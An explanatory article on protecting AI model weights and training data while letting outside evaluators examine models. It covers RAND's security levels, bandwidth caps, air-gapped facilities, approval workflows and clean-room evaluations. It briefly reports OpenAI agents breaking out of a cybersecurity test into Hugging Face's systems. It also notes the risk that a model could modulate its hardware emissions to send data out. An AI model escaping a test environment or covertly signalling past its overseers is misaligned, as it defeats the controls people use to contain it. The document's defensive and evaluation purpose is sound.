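# Secure computation and isolated storage for AI models and training data, and how outsiders can examine a model without receiving it

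## What is being protected, from whom, and why outsiders ask to see it

Secure computation and isolated storage are ways to keep an advanced AI model secret while it runs and while other people test it. The company that owns the model (the developer) wants nobody to copy it. Outside testers (evaluators) want to examine it because governments and customers otherwise have only the developer's word on how dangerous it is. Many evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Arrangements meant to satisfy both sides range from rooms without a network connection to chips that encrypt their own memory.

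### What a thief would take

A trained language model is a set of files. The largest files hold its weights, which are numbers, often billions and sometimes trillions of them, that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how large they are and how numbers pass from one to the next. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference code is the program that loads the weights and computes an answer to a new input. Training data are the texts, images and other material from which training derived the weights. A finished model runs without its training data, so a developer can store the data separately.

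*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model has to spend that much again and obtain the data and methods. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

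Weights are also easier to guard than the rest. They fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them out, and few jobs require anyone to read the full set. An engineer can remember an architecture. Much training data comes from the public web or from commercial sellers, who can sell it to others too. The know-how behind a model is even harder to contain, because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found that the experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation or at conferences.

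A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot recall stolen weights, because a copied file works as well as the original and the thief can copy it again. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never learn of the theft, as two of the RAND authors said in an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, which operate on the developer's servers. By mid-2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had permanently leaked. The count rests on press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

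### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data because each needs a different defence. Data at rest are stored on a disk or a backup. Encryption protects them well because the file is unreadable without the key, which leaves only the key to guard. Encryption is also routine for data in transit, which are moving between machines, because the sender can encrypt the file and the receiver can decrypt it.

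Data in use are in a computer's working memory and processor while a calculation runs. To produce each piece of an answer, the processor multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the user's prompt, and an ordinary processor can only do useful arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. So the software decrypts the weights into memory, and they stay there as long as the model serves customers, which for a commercial product is more or less permanently. An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, may be able to read them. The evaluator's test questions are exposed in the same way, since the model has to process them too.

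Engineers have two main responses. One is confidential computing, which runs the calculation in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of the computer whose memory the operator should not be able to read. The other is cryptography that calculates on data in scrambled form, which takes much more computation. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement for the security of weights, though in mid-2024 RAND still described it as at an early stage and not ready for production.

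### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of the subject uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, "Securing AI Model Weights". The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories. Several involve security failures that could happen in any office, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, or a forgotten second copy on a badly protected server. Others involve hardware and people, such as bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, planting a device or, at the extreme, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes "organizationally approved access", which, on its face, could cover an outside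 evaluator.

Strong protection against one category of attacker does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, even excellent encryption does not stop an engineer who has the key and a financial motive to misuse it.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The table gives the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, and some of the measures RAND adds at each level.

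| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the operation | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, managed keys, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with good access | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
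| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. A later project, the SL5 Standard, tries to specify what building to that level would involve.

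The levels are more useful as a common language than as a guarantee. They rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how a company at SL3 or SL4 fares against the attackers in the table. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND suspects that its estimates of attackers' abilities are too low, because most state operations never become public.

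One of the 38 vectors, distillation, doesn't require access to the stored weights. An attacker sends a model many prompts and trains a second model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Storing the weights in isolation doesn't prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the same interface as paying customers.

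### Why outsiders ask, and how much they see

Outsiders ask to examine a model because the developer would otherwise be the only one to assess its own work, although letting nobody near the model would be the safest way to protect it. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes him as saying of AI companies that "they kind of write their own rules". Outsiders may also catch what insiders miss. The most important error here is the false negative, in which tests fail to find a dangerous ability that the model has.

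Developers already give some outside evaluators access to their models, mostly by choice and often briefly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that laboratories share models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

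Part of the answer depends on how far into the model an evaluator can look, and the field uses three terms for this:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input) or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token.
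- White-box access opens everything, including gradients, which show how a small change in any weight would alter the output, and the freedom to train the model further.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a fourth term, "de facto white-box" access, under which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Much of the engineering in this field is meant to make such access possible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even full white-box access usually covers the weights, source code and training procedure but not the training data.

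*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that evaluators need at least black-box access, which lets them query a model but not see its internals. This access gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that this is not enough, because evaluators can examine far more if they can also use the model's internals to design attacks, train it further and study its inner workings. The two positions are compatible, because the first paper defends black-box access only as a minimum.

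But deeper access also puts the developer's secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees token probabilities can infer a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. They think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can probably contain the risk. These safeguards seem reasonable for documents, but it is less clear whether they would stop the attackers in the lower rows of RAND's table, since an evaluator with deep access becomes a target too.

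### Four parties and a bind

Two parties matter besides the developer and the evaluator: the cloud operator, which often owns the machines that run the model, and the chip maker, which designed their processors. The developer wants to hide its weights, architecture and inference code from the evaluator, and from the cloud operator if that is a different company. The evaluator wants to hide its questions, and sometimes its scoring methods, from the developer and the cloud operator. By default, the cloud operator can see everything its machines process. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator could also run a different program from the one its customer asked for and return false results. The chip maker matters because secure enclaves depend on secret numbers that it burns into each chip. If those numbers leak, or if the chip maker mishandles the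 keys it uses to vouch for its chips, the protection fails for everyone who relied on it. One company may fill two of these roles. Google, for example, owns the Gemini models and runs a cloud.

The trial that Trask and colleagues report shows how these interests conflict. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains a safety benchmark called AILuminate and keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on some of these prompts.

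If the evaluator sends the prompts through Google's interface, Google receives them in plain text. Even if Google promised to keep no logs and kept that promise, the evaluator could not check that the prompts had stayed out of the training data for later models. If they had ended up there, a good score would partly measure memorization. Accidental leaks of this kind seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark material in roughly half of 31 models.

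The other method is for Google to send AVERI the weights. AVERI could then run the test on its own machines without revealing its prompts, as anyone can with a model whose weights are public. But Google would then have a second copy of its model on computers it does not control, and everything on RAND's list would apply to AVERI's staff, offices and suppliers. Trask and colleagues say some evaluators with close ties to a developer get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but they know of no outside evaluator who has received readable frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. For this trial, the partners sent both the prompts and the weights into a secure enclave, an arrangement its designers call double-blind evaluation.

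No known way out of the bind does away with trust. Each asks for it from different people.

| Arrangement | What it does | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks and facilities | Keeps weights on machines with no outside connection | People with physical access; suppliers of the equipment inside |
| Access for vetted people only | Lets a few staff or visiting evaluators work under supervision | Those people, and whoever vets them |
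| Encrypted storage and backups | Makes stored copies useless without a key | Holders of the keys; operators of the machines that decrypt |
| Secure enclaves | Runs the model in memory that the cloud operator should not be able to read | The chip maker; the authors of the software inside; the cloud operator, not to collude with the chip maker |
| Double-blind evaluation | Brings secret questions and secret weights together in an enclave | The same parties, and the people who check each side's code |
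| Controlled study of internals | Lets evaluators run analyses without receiving the weights | The developer, to connect the real model; the evaluator, not to rebuild it from the results |
| Cryptographic computation | Calculates on hidden data, or proves a claim about them | No chip maker; the designers of the scheme and its software and, in some schemes, the participants, not to pool what they hold |
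| Remote examination of training data | Answers questions about the data without releasing a copy | The developer, to load the true and complete data; whoever approves the answers |

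## Isolated networks and facilities for model weights

Isolation reduces the number of ways to reach the weights or remove them. The degree of isolation can range from a barrier between two parts of a company's office network to a windowless building with no outside connection. Each step toward more isolation stops some attackers but also slows the researchers who work with the model.

### Segments and gateways

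On a poorly divided company network, an attacker who takes over one laptop can try to log in to every server the company owns. Network segmentation splits the network into zones with a checkpoint between them, so an intruder who gets in through a phishing email needs a second break-in to reach the weights. RAND lists segmentation among its controls for weights, along with blocking outside access to the servers that store them. Segmentation barely slows researchers, because those with a reason to cross between zones still can, but this also means it doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen one of their accounts.

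At SL3, RAND also recommends that companies keep weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else and not shared with other cloud customers. Researchers could no longer make extra copies at will. Setting up a full copy, such as for a new data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Researchers still have to use the model, so the protected zone needs a gateway, a controlled connection that accepts only certain kinds of requests. For the public, the gateway can accept and return text. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggests two functions, neither of which returns the weights. One takes the numbers that represent an input, runs them through the model and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients at the final layer and returns the corresponding gradients at the input.

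It is easy to choose the wrong functions. If a function returns even one weight, an engineer can call it repeatedly until he has them all. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with a loss function (the formula that scores its errors) of their own choosing, because they could work out the weights from the scores. Restricting access in this way hinders research much more than segmentation does. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, open the full weights and so wouldn't work through such a gateway.

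RAND offers a looser alternative for researchers who need flexibility. They may run any code in the same environment as the weights, provided that the environment limits how much data can leave.

### How long a theft takes

Limits on outgoing data (egress control) work because model weights take up so much storage. A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. Sending that over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the company caps the connection at 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 185 days.

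However, an attacker could steal a smaller version of the file. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, so RAND advises companies to assume that an attacker will do this before copying. The file would then be 0.5 TB and take about 46 days to copy over the capped connection.

RAND's suggested limits are far tighter than 1 megabit per second. At SL3, an environment that runs arbitrary code should release less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. At SL4, hardware should limit the total released across all connections to, for example, 5 percent per year. The SL4 percentage is higher, but it covers all connections combined, while the SL3 percentage covers only one type of interface. The limits for the 2 TB model are as follows.

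| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB (16 bits per weight) | Time to copy 0.5 TB (4 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| About 25 kbit/s (5 percent of 2 TB per year) | 20 years | 5 years |
| About 5 kbit/s (1 percent of 2 TB per year) | 100 years | 25 years |

Limiting bandwidth mainly gives the security team more time to notice a theft. At 1 gigabit per second, a theft that begins when the staff go home is finished before midnight. At 1 megabit per second, the team has at least 46 days to find it, and probably longer, because a thief who fills the whole connection will be conspicuous. A thief who uses a tenth of the connection to blend in with normal traffic needs about 460 days to take the 4-bit copy.

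These numbers make the defender's position look somewhat better than it is. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model work on each token, and RAND thinks the theft of a quarter of such a model's weights might already be dangerous. Sending out a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take under 12 days at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file in memory. On that basis, a 5 percent limit for the 2 TB model allows 10 gigabytes (GB) per year, or about 2.5 kilobits per second.

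Individual allowances also add up, so the limit that matters is the one on total output. RAND gives the example of researchers with at most 50 accounts in total, each allowed 1 GB of output per month. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take the 0.5 TB copy, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. Together, the accounts could release 600 GB a year, far above RAND's own 1 percent figure.

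RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. How much a cap would interfere depends largely on the kind of work. Reading text answers requires very little data, but studying activations requires a lot. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer would produce 2 megabytes of them for every token, which would take 16 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. A researcher studying activations would therefore have to analyze them inside the protected zone and take out only the results.

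A cap on the volume of data leaving a network protects only large secrets. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that a valuable research idea can be a couple of lines of code, which would pass through any of these limits in less than a second. A network cap also does not stop someone from carrying data out on a disk.

A low bandwidth cap also works poorly for a public service, because the service exists to send data out. If a token of English text takes about 4 bytes, a customer who receives 100 tokens per second uses 3.2 kilobits per second, and a line capped at 1 megabit per second can serve about 300 such customers at once. A million simultaneous customers need 3.2 gigabits per second, and a line that fast could carry the full 2 TB of weights in under an hour and a half. The company can still make its gateway pass only text from the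 model and monitor for unusual traffic, so a thief would have to disguise weights as answers. But it can no longer rely on a low cap, which would have worked even if the monitoring failed.

### Air gaps

An air gap removes the outside connection altogether. The most detailed public design for an AI company is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that sets out what protection at RAND's highest level would require. The company would develop, train and internally use its models on a private network with no link to any external network. Anything that needs the weights directly, including training, inference and the study of internals, would run in smaller networks inside it called Weight Enclaves. (Despite the name, these are separate groups of machines, not secure enclaves.) Hardware would cap the data leaving each Weight Enclave, which would limit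 what an attacker could extract even after getting onto the larger network. The draft doesn't yet give a figure for the cap.

An air gap stops an attacker in another country who needs a network connection, but not anything that staff or suppliers carry in. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reached its target through hacked suppliers, according to a press account that RAND cites.

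These restrictions would slow research severely. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so a researcher who changed a line of code would have to wait for colleagues to test and sign the new version before running it there. Untested code could still run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined machines without direct access to the weights. Repairs would also be slower, because RAND's SL5 measures bar staff from plugging an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service.

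The draft's rules may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a problem it lists among its open questions. Each Weight Enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect two of them directly. Transfers above the cap would travel on encrypted disks. A company that trains one model in several data centres has to keep the copies synchronised, and the draft offers only a speculative scheme in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day.

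Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that companies would find it extremely hard to move their best engineers to data centres in the desert, and that strict government-style compartmentalization of secrets would reduce productivity too much. The 2026 draft partly answers the first objection by allowing remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, to join the isolated network over encrypted links. Each link would pass through at least two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. But the office would have to meet the same building rules as the data centre, and the draft says it is uncertain whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker at all.

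### Buildings, emissions and deliveries

Network isolation does little to protect weights from someone who can walk up to the server. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public area to the machines, frequent searches for intruders (hourly, for example) and regular searches for unauthorised devices. At SL4, the company's hardware needs at least its own room, and RAND suspects that a standard cloud contract cannot provide this.

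Thiergart and colleagues borrow their SL5 building rules from ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, without windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a pair of interlocking doors that lets in one authorised person at a time. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, so nobody inside can join a video call. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys can adopt less of ICD 705 than one that also expects sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

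Computers give off faint radio signals and draw power in patterns that depend on what they are processing, and a well-equipped attacker nearby may be able to extract secrets from either. American agencies call the countermeasures TEMPEST. RAND's SL4 version is mostly careful placement, such as keeping machines away from windows, thin walls and untrusted equipment. The SL5 draft adds filtered power and radio shielding for the whole protected area. Racks that process the most sensitive models would get their own 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal to one ten-billionth. The draft also covers the less familiar risk that an advanced model could vary its computer's emissions on purpose to send messages out. It leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels. Shielding probably takes up less of researchers' time than the air gap does, but builders have to include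 it from the start.

Anything brought into the building is also a risk. An attacker who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every protection that later depends on it, so the draft calls for physical inspection of critical parts, including by X-ray, and for tests on a sample of AI chips before the company accepts a delivery. Engineers would check that the sampled chips refuse unsigned firmware and block the host computer from accessing their memory. Sampling is more likely to catch a careless supplier than a state that has tampered with a few chips. RAND would go further and, at SL5, accept hardware and software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. That rule is hard to follow because the industry buys most of its AI chips from a few firms, and Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to onshore the supply chain.

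Training data should be treated with as much suspicion as hardware, because an attacker can plant text that changes how a model behaves. In the SL5 design, all outside data stay in a physically separate staging area until automated filters have screened them. People review what the filters flag, or at least a sample of it. The delay might be tolerable if the filters worked well, but the authors concede that no available filter is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

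### The SL5 Standard and the hardware it waits for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the draft as version 0.1 in March 2026. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards institute NIST. An overlay leaves the catalogue's text as it is, fills in the blanks and adds guidance. For example, where the catalogue requires an organisation to isolate components of its choice, the overlay specifies the Weight Enclaves. Companies that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The draft covers 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families. It isn't a NIST document, and NIST has a separate project to write overlays for AI systems.

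Those 43 controls are only part of what SL5 needs. The work began with facilities, hardware and workforce because a company cannot add them quickly. A shielded building takes years to plan and construct, and chip makers must design in security features before a chip is manufactured. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but no company has to switch.

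Current AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, fall short of the design in three ways. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer it is plugged into, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a secure enclave in that computer's main processor. Chip makers also do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Finally, current products have no mechanism to stop an attacker from moving weights out by chaining together permitted operations that are harmless individually.

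The draft names two possible remedies for such chains. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator checks that operations run in an approved order, and users also don't have to trust the main processor. A company could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write. The draft leaves open whether either approach can handle ordinary training and inference.

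The draft's acknowledgements list security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a disclaimer that being listed does not imply endorsement. Nobody has reported building a data centre to this design or attacking one.

RAND's most pessimistic judgement, in 2024, was that nobody could then defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard practice. Its study also suggested that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, according to SecurityWeek. The SL5 Standard avoids this problem by removing the internet connection. It is intended mainly for a company that earns more from using its models internally than from selling access, because the models do most of its AI research.

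If a company keeps one copy of a model in an SL5 facility and serves customers from another copy on the internet, a thief will target the online copy. RAND exempted live services from its full network isolation for this reason and called for new devices that could hold the weights and answer requests without ever releasing them. In 2025, Thiergart listed whether inference can continue at all under SL5 among the unsolved problems. For now, complete isolation suits models that a company has not released or never intends to release.

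### What developers report and who has checked

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4, reports more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold weights. The system looks for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic hoped in time to set the limits low enough that a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would still struggle to copy the weights out before being detected. Introducing the limits also helped because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations in the table above for Claude.

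ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale. To pass its security test under the policy at the time, the company had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". The policy left out insiders working for a state and states' most advanced operations, so its aim was close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic said in its fuller report that the first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes that the company met even its own test. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording may not describe its present commitments.

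The other two leading American developers used different security standards in 2025. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended levels from RAND's scale according to what a model can do: SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed the kinds of security controls the company expected for models with "High" capability and didn't use RAND's levels. Both documents describe what a company plans to do when a model crosses a threshold, so they aren't evidence of what protects its servers today.

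Outsiders have described the companies' security less favorably than the companies themselves have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3. Thiergart estimated in the same year that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She noted that the companies' levels were not public. Neither source reports an audit, but both put the typical developer in mid-2025 well short of the protection RAND thinks necessary against states.

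The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and less demanding than SL5. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. For unreleased weights, the Code lists measures such as a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, restricted entry to data centres, and independent security reviews. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same goal. The reviews may be the most useful measure for outsiders, since they would let someone other than the developer check the security.

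Isolation has to be checked because people are often wrong about what their networks connect to. In 2026, several test environments that AI companies believed to be isolated turned out to have outside connections. A network diagram shows what engineers intended, so someone has to try to get data out of the finished system. RAND's SL4 measures include automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. The draft SL5 Standard includes a control for regular exfiltration tests but lets each company decide how often to run them. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though it lists as an open question whether such a certificate is worth much compared with one from the government.

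## Limiting access to vetted staff and visiting evaluators

Even if a company isolates its network well, some people must be able to use the weights inside it, and any of them could steal the weights or help someone else do so. The company can choose these people carefully, keep their number low and limit what each can do alone. Outside evaluators are a harder case because the company did not hire them, they may also work for a rival, and they expect to publish what they find.

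### One request to use the weights

Suppose an engineer wants to run a new safety test on an unreleased model. A careful company would take her request through these steps:

1. She proves who she is with a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret number and never releases it. The server sends a random challenge, she touches the key, and the key signs the challenge for that site's address only. A fake login page at another address gets nothing it can use.
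2. The server looks up her role, which lists what her job lets her do. She may start tests on this model and read the scores, but she may not open the weight files or switch off logging. Security engineers call this least privilege.
3. A colleague reads the request, which gives her reason and the exact code she wants to run, and signs it with his own key. His signature covers a fingerprint of the code, so she cannot swap in another program afterwards.
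4. The server issues a temporary credential that works only for this job and expires after, say, four hours.
5. A separate machine, which neither of them administers, records the request, the approval and what the job did. Someone from the security team later compares the record with the reason she gave.

A thief who has only a user's password cannot log in. Malware on the user's laptop is harder to stop, because it can wait until she logs in and then send requests in her name. Even then, it can do only what her role permits, and only until her credential expires.

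The log protects the weights only if a person or program monitors it in real time and can stop the job. A review the following week mostly helps to catch the thief.

An administrator who can edit roles can give themselves any access, so changes to roles also need a second person's approval. Companies may keep an emergency account that skips approval for when a live service fails and no approver is available, and attackers will want that account more than an engineer's.

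### What a second signature stops

Two-person approval stops a corrupt or coerced employee from acting alone. It also makes engineers less attractive targets for blackmail, because a criminal gains little by coercing an engineer if the engineer can't use the weights without a colleague's approval.

Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop two people who work together, and it does little if the approver signs without reading. Suppose that one employee in 200 would help a thief and that the server picks the approver at random. If honest approvers always spot a bad request, a dishonest engineer gets through about one time in 200. If they sign 90 percent of requests unread, she gets through about 90 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company should worry about carelessness at least as much as collusion. If the engineer can choose her own approver,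 she needs only one accomplice or one colleague who doesn't read requests.

Approvers get careless when they see too many requests. A company can let routine jobs run without a signature if they use previously reviewed code, which leaves approvers more time for unusual requests. It can also test approvers by submitting a few requests that should be rejected and counting how many they sign, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

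Even an attentive approver may not notice that 500 lines of code contain a way to copy the weights out. An attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops can also pass as two people to the server by waiting for each employee to touch their security key.

### Vetting, and know-how that people carry with them

Vetting is meant to keep out people who would misuse their access. A private employer can check identity and past jobs and, depending on the country, criminal records and debts. Governments granting security clearances also ask about foreign contacts, finances and personal conduct. But a background check mostly covers a person's past, so employers learn little from it about risks that arise later, such as new debt, a dispute with a manager or relatives whom a foreign intelligence service can threaten. Companies therefore also watch for warning signs among current staff, such as an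 engineer reading files unrelated to her work shortly before she resigns.

These controls protect weights better than they protect ideas. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's scheme for weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 attack vectors, compared with RAND's 38 for weights, and define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to a class of attacker.

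None of the five steps above applies to an idea that an engineer remembers. She can explain it over lunch without a request, a second signature or a log entry, and a visitor may be able to read it off a screen. She will still remember it at her next job, even if the company cancels her account on the day she leaves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central principle, meaning that a company should limit how many people and places hold a complete insight. For example, the team that chooses the training data might never learn the method that keeps training stable. At ISL1 and ISL2, this mostly extends ordinary business practice. ISL3 adds formal classification and separate compartments. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and companies might need government support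 and years of preparation. The higher levels would also restrict normal research, since researchers get many of their ideas from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies decide which insights justify these measures.

An evaluator who reads training code to judge whether a model is safe will learn some of these insights. She can't be made to forget them, though a contract can forbid her to use them elsewhere.

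### Visits, clean rooms and cleared testers

An evaluator who works on the developer's premises and machines doesn't need a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred option for this reason. The developer keeps control of the weights and training data, and the evaluator can still examine the model in depth.

The same paper judged the option unfeasible at the time because AI has no global authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and states may see foreign evaluators as spies or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. It recommended voluntary visits until governments agree on such a body. It also recommended training evaluators to handle confidential material and having them sign contracts with clear penalties, provided that these don't weaken protection for whistleblowers.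 The paper's objection applies mainly to compulsory inspections across borders, so an American company could still invite an American evaluator.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two were from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and the third was a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they at first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their findings, but there was too much material to read in that time, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

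Visits to a clean room follow stricter rules. The evaluator works on a computer with no outside connection, leaves her phone at the door and sees only what the developer has loaded. The developer's staff check her notes before she leaves, and the contract specifies what she may publish. Lawyers in patent disputes inspect source code under similar rules. This protects files well, but the company under examination decides which notes are too sensitive for her to take. Its staff may also be able to see her test questions, which double-blind evaluation is designed to prevent.

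Clean teams address the risk that people will remember confidential information they have seen. Companies considering a merger use them to study each other's prices. A small group sees the figures and reports only its conclusions. An evaluator can likewise separate the staff who know one developer's secrets from its other employees. The group METR has placed at Anthropic works this way. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the group's work.

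The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers have discussed going further, by having company employees watch evaluators as they work and by barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would reduce leaks between rivals, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to compare how two companies do the same job and notice if one does it badly. It would also limit the use of evaluators who are already scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

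A company's staff may not know enough about nuclear weapons to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous, so the Forum considers outside testing particularly helpful in classified areas. A government tester with a security clearance can compare the answer with classified knowledge and tell the company only the result. The public may then get a summary that outsiders cannot check. A clearance shows only that a government trusts the tester with its own secrets, so the developer still needs an agreement about its trade secrets.

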